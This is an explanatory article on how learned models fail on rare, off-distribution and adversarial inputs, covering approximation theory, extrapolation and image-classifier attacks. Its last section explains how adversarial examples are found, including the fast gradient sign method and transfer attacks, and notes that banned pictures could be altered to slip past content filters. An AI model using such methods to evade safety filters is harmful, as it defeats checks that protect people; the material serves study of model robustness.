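# Edge-case inputs and unexpected behaviour of models that approximate functions without known solutions

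## Approximating functions nobody can solve

A machine-learned model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training program sets by fitting the function to examples. Engineers use such models mostly when they cannot write the rule themselves. No programmer can list the conditions under which a grid of pixels shows a cat, and no computer can work out the best move in the middle of a game of Go. Each problem still has a target function, which maps inputs to correct answers, and a model that imitates it is called a learned approximator.

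Learned approximators often do very well on typical inputs but fail badly on a particular input in a way their average score doesn't predict. This happens without an attacker, though an attacker who knows of the weakness can search for such inputs. The failures are hard to find in advance because the people testing the model usually don't have the right answers either.

### Fitting by average error

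Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, a set of notes for physicists, writes a neural network as a function φ_θ(x), where x is the input and θ is the list of parameters. The training data are pairs (x, y) of an input and its supposedly correct answer. For each pair a loss function measures how far off the output is, for instance by the squared difference (φ_θ(x) − y)², and the training program adds up the losses:

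L(θ) = Σᵢ ℓ(φ_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Dividing by the number of examples turns the sum into an average without changing which parameters make it smallest. Gradient descent, the usual method, then repeatedly shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers L.

An input affects this procedure only through its term in the sum. The examples are drawn at random from a population of inputs called the training distribution. Suppose one kind of input makes up one ten-millionth of that population and the training set holds a million examples. There is about a 90% chance that the set contains no input of this kind. L then has no term for it, and no step of gradient descent responds to errors on it. If one such input does appear, its error has a weight of only one millionth in the average.

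*Universal Approximation* (Sutherland, 2025), a set of university course notes, gives a small, exact example of the trade between average error and largest error. The correct answer is 1 for every number above zero and 0 for the rest. The approximator outputs 0 up to zero, rises in a straight line to 1 at some small number s, and stays at 1 from there on. It is wrong only between 0 and s, so its average error is smaller than the probability that an input falls in that interval. As s shrinks, the average error goes to zero for any distribution of inputs. But just above zero, the output is still close to 0 where the correct answer is 1, so the largest error stays at about 1 however small s becomes.

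A model can therefore have good average-case performance but very poor worst-case performance (how it does on the input that is worst for it). Sutherland proves that if two functions never differ by more than some small amount, their average losses differ by at most a fixed multiple of that amount, provided that the loss function is not too steep. But a small average error does not guarantee a small maximum error.

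Testing on fresh examples from the same distribution does not fix this. A test set of ten thousand examples has about a 1% chance of including any from a region that holds a millionth of the distribution. The model could be wrong everywhere in that region, and the test would almost certainly not reveal it.

The output on a rare input can still be right. It depends on the form of the model, the influence of more common examples nearby, and the parameters from which training started. Halverson points out that the computer draws those starting parameters at random, and that different draws give different functions. Two networks may therefore fit the same data equally well and disagree elsewhere. The output on a new kind of input is often good, and learned models would be of little use otherwise, but a low average loss is very weak evidence that it will be good.

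### Three senses of "no known solution"

The rules of Go determine who has won every finished game, so the best move in every position is well defined and could in principle be found by working backwards from finished games. But the board has 361 points, each empty, black or white, which allows about 10^172 arrangements (not all of them legal), too many for any conceivable computer to go through.

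Physicists know the equations that govern the motion, heat and moisture of the air, but they have no closed-form solution, meaning a formula that would give next Thursday's weather from today's measurements. Forecasting centres instead step the equations forward in time on a grid. This is already an approximation, because anything smaller than a grid cell has to be estimated.

No formal definition determines what a picture shows. Seca (2021), in *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning*, asks what a model trained to name the most salient object should output for a bucket of oranges. "Bucket" and "oranges" are both defensible, and whoever labels the training pictures has to pick one. Seca also discusses a photograph of an estate car whose wheels are in plain view. If the photograph's only label is the type of car, training rewards full confidence in that label and none in "car wheel".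 The target function is partly a labelling convention, so when two careful people disagree about a label, no further fact can settle the disagreement.

The difference affects how one can check a model. More computation can settle some Go positions near the end of a game, and a forecast can be compared with the weather that follows. The only way to check a model's output for a picture is to ask more people.

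### What the universal approximation theorem guarantees

A well-known mathematical result seems to offer some reassurance. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, considered networks with a single hidden layer, which compute sums of the form

G(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

where σ is a fixed function that rises from 0 to 1 (a sigmoid) and the a, w and b are parameters. Let f be any continuous function on the unit cube, the region where every input coordinate lies between 0 and 1. For any tolerance ε, however small, there is a sum of this form that differs from f by less than ε at every point of the cube. This is a worst-case guarantee, and so in one respect it is stronger than anything that a low average loss provides.

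Halverson gives a fairly simple reason why it holds: a very steep sigmoid is nearly a step, the difference of two steps is a bump, and enough bumps of the right heights can trace any curve. Sutherland calculates that for a function of one variable whose slope never exceeds M, a staircase of M/ε steps, rounded up, is enough to stay within a tolerance of ε. With a slope of at most 10 and a tolerance of 0.01, that makes a thousand units.

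The count grows very fast with the number of input coordinates. In Sutherland's construction for d coordinates, small boxes replace the steps, and their number grows like (1/δ)^d, where δ is the width of a box. A 100-pixel picture, with boxes a tenth of a unit wide, would need 10^100 boxes. Sutherland adds that such growth is unavoidable if the network must approximate arbitrary continuous functions. Cybenko suspected that most approximation problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms", and stressed that the paper dealt only with whether an approximation exists. The functions people care about may well be much easier to approximate than arbitrary ones, but the theorem does not show whether they are.

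Universality also doesn't guarantee that training will find the right parameters, since, as Halverson notes, an excellent set can exist without gradient descent ever reaching it. Sutherland cites a proof that finding the best parameters is NP-hard even for a single unit of a common type, which means that no known method solves every case in reasonable time. Sutherland also observes that decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions, have the same universality. Universality can therefore hardly explain why neural networks work well.

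The restriction to a bounded region matters most for unusual inputs. Cybenko's cube is one example of a compact (closed and bounded) set. Halverson states the theorem for any compact set, but not for the whole space of possible inputs. The theorem guarantees little outside the region. If two target functions agree on the cube but differ by 100 at some point outside it, the same network can satisfy the theorem for both, yet its output at that point must be wrong by at least 50 for one of them.

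Even inside the region, a continuous network that sorts inputs into classes must get some points near the border between two classes wrong, because the correct answer jumps there and the network's output cannot. Cybenko proved that the total volume of these points can be made arbitrarily small, but noted that the result does not guarantee where they lie. For a single closed region, Cybenko describes a network that is right everywhere inside it and everywhere further than ε away from it. In the thin shell between, the answer depends on which network is chosen.

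*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a sceptical paper about artificial intelligence, builds on the same limits. It argues that the theorem covers fixed functions on compact domains, whereas natural systems have open and shifting domains, so universality gives no reason to think that a network could learn such systems. This is a fair reading of the theorem, but the lack of a guarantee does not prove that a network will fail. One has to measure how well a trained network does on a shifting system.

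### Rare, strange and hostile inputs

Several terms for troublesome inputs are easily confused. Suppose a pet door uses a camera and a classifier, trained on photographs of cats and dogs, to open for cats and stay shut for dogs.

A hairless cat in a knitted jumper is an edge case, meaning a legitimate but rare input for which training has done little to constrain the output. The training set may well include a few such photographs. An off-distribution input is one that the training distribution produces very rarely or never. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a fish shown to a cat-and-dog classifier that has never been trained on fish. The fish is off-distribution but not an edge case, because the classifier was never meant to recognise fish. A fox at the pet door is both, because foxes do visit gardens and the door should stay shut for them.

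An adversarial input is one that a person or a search program has chosen to make the model fail. The jumper, the fish and the fox were not adversarial, because nobody chose them to cause trouble. If a neighbour holds up ordinary photographs of his terrier, one after another, until the pet door opens, the photograph that works is adversarial because of how he picked it, even though the training set may contain thousands like it. The attack surface is all the ways an outsider can influence what the model receives. For the pet door, it includes everything that fits in front of the lens, and the wireless link if the pictures travel over one.

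When someone is choosing the inputs, their rarity in the training distribution offers no protection, so worst-case performance is what matters. CSET warns that people cannot always tell which inputs will be meaningfully different for the model, so even a careful designer may be unable to list the strange ones beforehand. For example, a network trained on black-and-white pictures of cats and dogs will probably cope with colour ones, though the change is obvious to any human viewer.

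### The oracle problem

Testing a program normally means running it and comparing its output with the correct one. Software engineers call a procedure for deciding whether an output is correct a test oracle. In *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*, Weyuker (1982) examined what happens when there isn't one. As summarised in lecture slides by COINSE, a software-engineering research group, a program is non-testable if nobody can write an oracle for it or if using one would take an impractical amount of effort. One type of non-testable program is written to find an answer that nobody has yet. The slides put most scientific computation in this group.

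Learned approximators have the same difficulty almost by definition. Marijan and Gotlieb (2022), in *Software Testing for Machine Learning*, connect them to Weyuker's non-testable programs because they must give answers where nobody knows the correct ones beforehand. In practice, the labelled data serve as the oracle. Seca notes that the model may then deviate from what its makers wanted even when the training code has no bugs, because the data misrepresent the problem. Labels also cost money, and they exist only for inputs that somebody has collected. Inputs too rare to shape the model are therefore also mostly missing from the labelled data used to test it.

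One early remedy, which Marijan and Gotlieb trace to Weyuker, is the pseudo-oracle, in which the tester runs several programs written for the same task and treats any disagreement as a sign of error. However, separate programs can share a mistake, and this problem seems at least as serious for models trained on the same data, because they have the same gaps. Disagreement is still informative when it occurs, and Seca reports that researchers have used it to find pictures with ambiguous labels.

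Testers can also check a model without having the full answer. They can search for obvious blunders, such as a strong Go program losing to a very weak opponent. Verification can prove mathematically that a partial property of the output holds for every input in a stated region, or find a counterexample, a concrete input on which the property fails. A metamorphic relation links the outputs for two related inputs. For example, if a classifier calls a photograph a cat and its mirror image a dog, a tester can tell that something is wrong without knowing what the animal is. Sometimes testers can wait for the real outcome, as with a weather forecast, although an event that happens once in a century leaves very few forecasts to check.

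## A small network fitted to a curve

A network with one input and one output is small enough to work through by hand, yet it has several of the same faults as larger models. For example, a network might be trained to approximate x² using only inputs from −3 to 3. Because x² is easy to calculate, anyone can check the network's output inside or outside that range.

### Straight pieces on a parabola

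A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z). With a single input, the unit's graph is flat on one side of some point and a sloping line on the other. A ReLU network adds the outputs of many such units, so its graph is made of straight pieces with a kink wherever a unit switches on or off.

One such chain joins the points of the parabola at the whole numbers: (−3, 9), (−2, 4), (−1, 1) and so on up to (3, 9). Written as a network, it is

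g(x) = 9 − 5(x + 3) + 2 max(0, x + 2) + 2 max(0, x + 1) + 2 max(0, x) + 2 max(0, x − 1) + 2 max(0, x − 2)

Two more ReLU units can supply the straight term at the front. The slope starts at −5, and each unit adds 2 once x passes its kink, so the last piece has a slope of 5. The fit is good inside the range, with an error of 0.25 in the middle of each piece and less elsewhere. Between 2 and 3, for example, the chain follows the line 5x − 6, which gives 6.5 at x = 2.5, where the correct value is 6.25.

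At x = 10 every unit is on and there are no more kinks, so the last piece continues and the output is 5 × 10 − 6 = 44 instead of the correct value, 100.

More data would allow finer pieces. If each piece has width h, the largest error inside the range is h²/4, the last slope is 6 − h, and the output at x = 10 is 51 − 7h.

| Width of a piece | Largest error on [−3, 3] | Last slope | Output at x = 10 |
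|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 5 | 44 |
| 0.1 | 0.0025 | 5.9 | 50.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.000025 | 5.99 | 50.93 |

From the first row to the last, the error inside the fitted interval falls by a factor of 10,000, while the output at 10 rises slowly towards 51 but cannot exceed it. The universal approximation theorem guarantees only the improvement inside the interval.

Trained networks behave much like this chain. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) fitted x² on the same range with ReLU networks of twelve hidden units, using 5, 10, 25 and 150 evenly spaced examples. The error fell from 0.399 to 0.052, although the number of kinks in use rose only from 10 to 12. The extra examples mostly moved the kinks to better places. There are no data beyond the last example to fit with another kink, so the outermost piece continues indefinitely. If its slope is about 6, the output there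 is roughly 6x − 9, and the gap to the parabola grows without limit.

Networks built from other kinds of unit fail in other ways. A network of sigmoid units levelled off outside the range, near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. Rocha and colleagues also tried GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in language models. The GELU network approached a straight line on each side, rather than flattening on one side as a single GELU unit does. At x = 200 its output was about 1,100, while the correct value is 40,000.

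The same kind of ReLU network does very well if the target is |x| instead of x². The graph of |x| is two straight lines that meet at zero, and if the training range includes that kink, the network can continue both lines correctly to any distance. Rocha and colleagues conclude that a model generalises outside its training distribution only when its computation has the same structure as the process that generated the data, which is a much broader claim than a few curves can support. But the contrast between x² and |x| suggests that the failure at 10 comes from a mismatch between the shapes of the target and the model, since the distance from the data is the same in both cases.

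An attacker can change only one number, the input x, and doesn't need to search for a bad value because any large x will do. Rejecting every x outside [−3, 3] is an equally easy defence.

### Many functions fit the same data

The training examples on [−3, 3] do not determine the right answer at x = 10, so the answer of 51 does not by itself show a fault in the training method. A second target function could equal x² up to x = 3 and 6x − 9 from there on. The two parts join smoothly, since both have the value 9 and the slope 6 at x = 3. Both targets give the same training examples, yet the right answer at x = 10 is 100 for the first and 51 for the second. No procedure that uses only these examples can determine which target produced them. Statisticians say that the continuation is not identifiable from the data.

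The second target may look contrived, but natural functions have the same problem. The ninth-order Taylor polynomial of sin x is

x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! − x⁷/7! + x⁹/9!

and it differs from sin x by less than 0.01 everywhere between −π and π. At 2π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 11.9. At 3π the gap is nearly 800.

*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) examines what determines a network's output outside its training range. The researchers trained a network to compute sin x from x between −π and π, then tested it between π and 3π. Its average error there was 155.9% of the average size of the sine, which is worse than always outputting zero. They then trained an identical network with (sin x, cos x) as the input instead of x. Both networks had an error of 0.3% inside the training range, but the second also had an error of 0.3% outside it.

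This is because x and x + 2π give the same pair of features, so the test range gave the second network no new inputs. The example is very easy, since one of the two features is already the answer. The method also works only if the target is periodic. The second network was wrong by 99.8% when measured against the Taylor polynomial, which is not periodic. Aguilar and colleagues argue that whoever picks the features and the type of model also picks how the function continues outside the training range, often without noticing, and that the error on the training range hardly reflects this choice.

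They found something similar in real data. Kepler's third law relates a planet's orbital period to its distance from its star and the star's mass. A network trained on 1,881 planets that orbit close to their stars had an error of 79.0% on planets further out. Ordinary linear regression on the logarithms of the same quantities had an error of 3.8%, because Kepler's law is a straight line in logarithms. A network given the logarithms still had an error of 60.9%, so the logarithms alone were not enough, and the model also had to extrapolate in a straight line.

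Noise in the measurements makes the candidates even harder to separate. Aguilar and colleagues prove that if two functions differ by ε on the training range (as a root-mean-square average), and each of n measurements has random noise of size σ, then no test on those measurements can guarantee a success rate above

Φ(√n ε / 2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the sine and its polynomial, ε is about 0.00145 if the inputs are evenly spread. With a hundred measurements and noise of 0.1, the limit is about 53%, barely better than tossing a coin. A guarantee of 95% would take more than 50,000 measurements.

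Without noise, the two functions can in principle be told apart, but cross-validation, the usual method of choosing between models, still made mistakes. It repeatedly holds back a random part of the training data as a test, and it picked the periodic features in 81.3% of 300 trials and a polynomial in the rest. Holding back a strip of data at the edge of the range instead gave the right choice every time. This is an easy and sensible precaution, but it can only reject continuations that go wrong within the strip, and two functions may well diverge further out.

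Physicists nevertheless often extrapolate successfully. In *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025) call extrapolation an ill-posed problem, because the true function could do infinitely many different things outside the observed range. They prefer functions that obey simple differential equations, as physical laws tend to do. They also prove that a network of sigmoid or tanh units with one input converges exponentially to a constant on either side of its training range, so it cannot follow a wave or a parabola for long. When they combined subnetworks of different depths into one model, the squared error outside the range fell from 1.172 to 0.082 for a sine, which suited the new model better, but rose from 0.0018 to 0.0076 for tanh, which the old model already suited.

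### Straight lines along rays

Training affects the output at x = 10, even though no example lies there. Suppose gradient descent corrects an error at x = 2.9 by raising the coefficient of the unit max(0, x − 2) by 0.1. The output rises by 0.09 at x = 2.9 and by 0.8 at x = 10, almost nine times as much.

A formula due to Domingos extends this to smooth models trained in very small steps. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) presents the final output at any input as the output before training plus a contribution from every training example. The size of each contribution depends on the model's error at that example during training, and on how strongly parameter changes that alter the output at that example also alter the output at the new input. The output far from the training data therefore consists of the random starting value and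 the side effects of corrections made at the training examples.

*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes how these side effects combine in a ReLU network with any number of inputs. A ReLU network has finitely many pieces, so its output must eventually become a straight line along any ray tv, where v is a direction from the origin and t is the distance. The paper proves that this happens soon rather than very far away, with the slope coming within ε of its final value once t reaches some multiple of 1/ε. The proof covers two-layer networks under idealised conditions (infinite width and infinitely small training steps). In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, a straight line fitted the outputs just outside the training range almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.99.

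A ReLU network can therefore extrapolate a target correctly only if the target is nearly straight along rays from the origin. This rules out x², cosines and square roots. Even a linear target can be extrapolated wrongly if all the training examples are positive. If the target is 2x, for example, the functions 2x, 2|x| and 2 max(0, x) fit those examples equally well, and a ReLU network can represent all three, but at x = −5 they give −10, 10 and 0. Linear regression would avoid this problem, because 2x is the only straight line among them.

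Xu and colleagues prove that a two-layer network, given enough data, recovers a linear target everywhere if the training distribution contains a connected region that extends in every direction from the origin, such as a cube around it. When the training examples had one coordinate fixed, or some coordinates limited to one sign, errors outside the training distribution became much larger. They connect this with spurious correlations in images. If camels appear only in deserts, some combinations of features are missing from the data, and the condition isn't met.

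In experiments with other units, networks of tanh units could continue a tanh curve beyond the training range if that range was wide enough. Two-layer networks whose units square their input could continue a quadratic, but four-layer ones could not, because stacking squares produces higher powers.

### Confident or cautious far from the data

These results concern networks that output a quantity. A classifier instead produces a score f_k for each class k, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into confidences that add up to 1:

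confidence in class k = exp(f_k) / Σ_r exp(f_r)

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that scaling up almost any input x drives a ReLU classifier's confidence towards 100%, although ideally confidence would be low on inputs unlike the training data. As the scaling factor α grows, αx crosses finitely many linear pieces and then stays in one. Every score is then a straight line in α, and unless two classes have exactly the same slopes, one score's lead over the rest grows at a steady rate. With two classes and a lead of 0.5α, the confidence is 99.3% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 20. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common remedy for overconfidence, only means that α must be larger to reach the same confidence.

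The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without limit, and Hein and colleagues note that pixel brightness is bounded. They multiplied images of random noise by increasing factors until a classifier's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on small photographs in ten classes, and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. The limit on brightness gave little protection in practice, since over 98% of the images still received a confidence above 95% after the enlarged values were forced back into the valid pixel range.

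In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that networks' outputs moved closer to the best constant guess as inputs became less like the training data. This guess is the single answer that would give the lowest average loss on the training data if the network had to ignore its input. For the parabola with squared loss and evenly spread examples, it is 3, the average of x² on [−3, 3]. For a classifier, it is the share of each class in the training data. The pattern held across eight datasets of pictures and text, and with three loss functions. Kang, Setlur and colleagues therefore dispute the general view that networks behave erratically and overconfidently on unfamiliar inputs.

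Kang and colleagues traced this to how the trained networks process unfamiliar inputs. After training, each layer's weights respond mainly to the few directions in which the training inputs vary. An unfamiliar input has less of its signal in those directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer. The constants that each layer adds regardless of the input then dominate the output, and in the trained networks these constants combined to produce something close to the best constant guess. They do not claim to know exactly when this pattern holds, and they report exceptions, including adversarial inputs.

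Both findings can hold for one network because "far from the data" means something different in each. Hein's inputs get larger along a fixed direction. Kang's are rotated digits, noisy photographs or sketches, whose values stay in about the same range as the training data but lie in directions to which the weights respond weakly. A sketch may produce a weak signal and a low-confidence prediction, but multiplying all its values by a thousand can strengthen that signal until the network predicts one class with near certainty.

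Hein's measurements show both effects. The digit classifier's average confidence was 99.1% on new digits but only 49.2% on greyscale photographs, much as Kang would predict. The ten-class photograph classifier's confidence fell less, from 94.9% on pictures like those it was trained on to 80.0% on house numbers. But when a search program changed each pixel in pictures of noise by up to 0.3 of the brightness range, the average confidence of every normally trained network rose to essentially 100%.

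Rocha and colleagues attribute the split to architecture. A network diverges if its output is unbounded and it has no layers that rescale its internal signals, while networks with many inputs and such layers tend to settle on a constant. This explains why the network fitted to the parabola behaves differently from those given photographs. It doesn't fully account for Hein's classifiers, whose outputs must lie between 0 and 1 but still reach the wrong end of that range.

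Kang's result describes a tendency across whole datasets, so it is reassuring about ordinary unfamiliar inputs. But it doesn't protect against an attacker, who needs only one exception. A predictable output can also be inaccurate. At x = 10, a network that fell back to 3 would be further from the correct value of 100 than one that gave 51.

Training can, however, make the fallback harmless. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each possible answer. The reward was 1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always guessing the same class gets an average reward of −3.5, so the best constant policy is to abstain. Networks that drifted towards that policy on unfamiliar inputs abstained more often, as intended.

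### Disagreement between retrained copies

A tester who doesn't know the right answers can often train the same network again and compare the copies. Suppose a network for the parabola starts with a unit c·max(0, x − 5), where c is random. This unit outputs zero on every training example, so plain gradient descent never changes it. At x = 10 it adds 5c to the output. Two copies could therefore agree everywhere between −3 and 3 and still differ at 10 because of their random starting values.

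D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on new examples from the training distribution. Which model it returns depends on details such as the random seed (the number used to generate the starting parameters and other random choices). To detect underspecification, they retrained models with different seeds and gave them stress tests, which are evaluations on specially designed inputs. Some tests compare subgroups of the data, some use a shifted distribution such as noisy pictures, and some change a single input and check whether the output changes as it should (a use of metamorphic relations).

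Models with the same score on ordinary tests performed differently under stress tests in every field studied, including medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. The spread between models matters more here than the average drop in performance. If every copy fails in the same way, the training data probably favour the wrong solution. If only some copies fail, the data allowed a better model, but training produced a worse one by chance.

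In *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024) trained 100 copies of a three-layer ReLU network to tell the number 0 from the number 1, using only those two inputs as training data. All the copies classified 0 and 1 correctly, but their outputs for inputs between 0 and 1 varied widely with the seed. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the training inputs made the copies behave much more alike.

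This suggests using several copies of the network, trained with different seeds but otherwise identical, as a pseudo-oracle. A wide spread in their outputs on the inputs of interest would be a warning. The main drawback is the extra training, which takes little compute for a small network but can be impractical for a very large one.

Like other pseudo-oracles, the test can't detect a mistake that every copy shares. On the parabola, every well-trained ReLU network has a last slope of around 6, so most copies will agree on a value near 51 at x = 10. Rocha and colleagues measured this effect with the function sin(x² + y²). They trained six copies on points between 1 and 2.2 units from the origin and tested them at distances of up to 4. The disagreement between copies was less than a quarter of their actual error, far too small to serve as an error bar. For another target, the inverse square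 of the distance, the disagreement was only 9% of the error.

A simple range check would have done better on the first of these targets, a sine, which always stays between −1 and 1. The six copies had average errors above 4, which is impossible for a model whose outputs stay in that range, so some outputs must have been obviously wrong. But a check like this requires someone to know such a fact about the target beforehand.

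Copies also agree when they have all learnt the same shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the surgical ink doctors had used to mark suspicious spots. Ink is a useful clue in such training data, so retraining with a new seed will probably produce another network that relies on it. Agreement between copies is therefore weak evidence that an output is right.

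### The convex hull and the word "extrapolation"

With one input variable, interpolation is easy to tell from extrapolation, because 2.5 lies between training examples and 10 does not. With many variables, the standard definition uses the convex hull of the data, the set of all weighted averages of the training inputs. In a plane, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. An input inside the hull counts as interpolation, and an input outside it counts as extrapolation.

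Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argued that this definition fails for the data people use to train large networks. With more than about a hundred dimensions, a new input almost never lies inside the hull of a training set of realistic size.

If a million training points and one new point are drawn at random from a normal distribution in 100 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate, the new point typically lies about 10 units from the origin (the square root of 100). The distance each training point extends in the direction of the new one is a normal variable with a standard deviation of 1, so the chance that it exceeds 10 is below 10⁻²³. Every point in the hull is a weighted average of training points, so it can't extend further in any direction than the furthest of them. The chance that a new point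 10 units from the origin lies in the hull of all million training points is therefore below 10⁻¹⁷, even though it comes from the same distribution.

This undermines the simple defence that worked for the parabola. Rejecting everything outside the range of the data does no harm with one input, but in 100 dimensions, rejecting everything outside the hull would reject practically every legitimate input. Checking each coordinate separately is too permissive, since it accepts any strange combination of individually normal values.

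Lying outside the hull cannot by itself explain why models fail, because image classifiers get most new pictures right, and almost all of those pictures are outside the hull. Lying inside it doesn't guarantee a reliable prediction either. Müller's hundred networks gave different outputs for 0.5, which is in the hull of 0 and 1, halfway between them. Xu and colleagues instead define extrapolation as prediction outside the set of inputs that the training distribution can produce, and 0.5 is a case of extrapolation under that definition. A claim that a network "cannot extrapolate", or that it extrapolates well, may therefore be true under one definition and false under the other.

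Plain distance from the training data is a poor substitute for either definition. The function sin(x² + y²) repeats whenever x² + y² grows by 2π, so a point where this sum is 8 has the same answer as one where it is about 1.72, which is well inside the training range. Rocha and colleagues calculate that 56.3% of their distant test points match a training distance in this way. Anyone who has recognised the pattern in the training data can answer these points exactly, but a detector that rejects inputs by distance would reject them first, because they were on average further from the training data than the remaining 43.7%.

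## Image classifiers and small input changes

The network fitted to a parabola failed far from its data, but image classifiers also fail on pictures almost identical to ones they classify correctly. A change too faint for a person to see can turn a correct answer into a confident wrong one, and a search program can find such a change for almost any picture. Random changes of the same size rarely do this, so a tester who tries only those will probably conclude the classifier is stable.

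A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has three brightness values per pixel, or 150,528 in total. Each value is normally a whole number from 0 to 255, which software rescales to between 0 and 1, so a change of one brightness level equals 1/255.

### The discovery of adversarial examples

It seemed natural to assume that a good classifier would give the same answer for a picture and for anything very close to it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that this was false. They looked for the smallest change r that would make a classifier give a picture x some wrong label l of their choice. An exact answer was too hard to compute, so they used a standard optimisation program to minimise

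c|r| + loss(x + r, l)

The first term keeps the change small, and the second falls as the classifier's output moves towards l. Szegedy and colleagues found a suitable change for every picture and every network they tried. With AlexNet, a well-known photograph classifier, the changes averaged 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two brightness levels. AlexNet labelled a random selection of the altered photographs "ostrich". The researchers called such pictures adversarial examples, which is still the usual name.

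On handwritten digits, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 (the whole brightness range) made the digits hard to read, but accuracy was still 51%. Changes about a sixteenth of that size, found by an optimisation program, reduced accuracy to zero.

Other networks, including some trained on entirely different examples, also misclassified many of the altered pictures. One digit classifier misclassified 20.3% of the pictures altered to fool a larger one, but made no errors when the pictures instead had random noise stronger than the alterations. The larger classifier misclassified only 6.6% of the pictures altered to fool the smaller one.

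This transfer between networks exposes more classifiers to attack, because an attacker doesn't need the parameters of the classifier under attack. They can train a similar one, search for inputs that fool it, and try those inputs on the original. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) describes content filters as an obvious target. Someone could alter a banned picture until the filter lets it through, although human viewers would still recognise what it shows.

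### Many small changes that add up

Early explanations blamed the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Their argument starts with a classifier that computes a single score, w·x, by multiplying each of n pixel values by a weight and adding up the results. If an attacker adds a change η to the picture, the score becomes

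w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

Suppose an attacker can change each pixel value by at most ε. The attacker raises the score most by adding ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracting ε wherever it is negative. Each change then raises the score, and the total increase is εmn, where m is the average absolute value of the weights and n is the number of weights.

With 150,528 values, weights of size 0.01 and a change of 8/255 per value, the score moves by about 47. A change of one brightness level, the smallest an ordinary image file can store, would still move it by almost 6. In a two-class softmax classifier, a lead of 10 over the other class is enough to give the leading class a probability of almost 1.

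If the attacker instead adds or subtracts 8/255 at random, most of the terms cancel, so the size of the total is typically εm√n, or about 0.12. The change aligned with the weights is √n times as effective, or 388 times for a picture of this size, although both changes alter every value by the same amount. The chance that a random pattern moves the score by even 1 is below 10⁻¹⁴. A million random tests could therefore miss a weakness that an attacker who knows the weights can exploit in one attempt.

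A deep network has no single list of weights, but calculus provides a substitute. The gradient of the loss with respect to the picture lists how fast the loss rises as each pixel value increases. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, makes the change

η = ε sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

where J is the loss, θ the parameters and y the correct label. Computing it takes about as much work as one step of training on that picture.

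"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports tests on handwritten digits in which each pixel value could change by up to 0.25. Changes of this size are visible but leave the digits easy to read. The error rate of a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. These results support the explanation that networks are vulnerable because they are roughly linear, since the method used to choose the changes assumes this and would work poorly if it were false. The explanation also accounts for the vulnerability of simple linear classifiers, which the complexity of deep networks can't explain.

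*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that a picture and its adversarial version usually lie on different linear pieces of a ReLU network. It also found that the network switches between pieces more often along the direction of the attack than along random directions, and concluded that the basic assumption of the linear explanation of adversarial examples is false. This rules out the strict version of the explanation, in which the network is exactly linear between the two pictures. It is weaker evidence against a looser version, because the network's output can still rise steadily across many short pieces, and many small effects can add up along the way.

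### Rival explanations

The linear argument shows how tiny changes can add up, but it doesn't explain why a network is sensitive to directions that mean nothing to people. These directions may help the network classify images. For example, photographs of cats may share a faint texture that people never notice but that helps predict the label "cat". Training reinforces any pattern that lowers the average loss, so the network would learn to use the texture, and an attacker could then fake it.

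In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues relabelled a dataset to test whether the small changes that fool an image classifier are just meaningless quirks of that network. A search program slightly alters a photograph of, say, a dog until an existing network classifies it as a cat. The researchers then label the altered photograph "cat", although it still looks like a dog. They treat the other photographs in the same way and train a new network on the results. The new training set looks full of mistakes to a human, yet the new network learns to classify unaltered photographs correctly. The alterations must therefore contain information that also holds for real cats, so they can't all be quirks of the first network. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, count this result among the main facts that any theory of adversarial examples must explain.

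Another possible explanation is the geometry of high dimensions. Suppose that inputs follow a normal distribution in 150,528 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, and that a classifier is wrong on 1% of them. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, at least half of all inputs then lie within 2.33 units of an error, whatever the shape of the error region. This is very close compared with a typical input's distance from the origin, which is about 388 units. Reducing the error rate to one in ten billion would increase the distance to an error only to about 6.4 units, so good average performance does very little to keep errors away from ordinary inputs.

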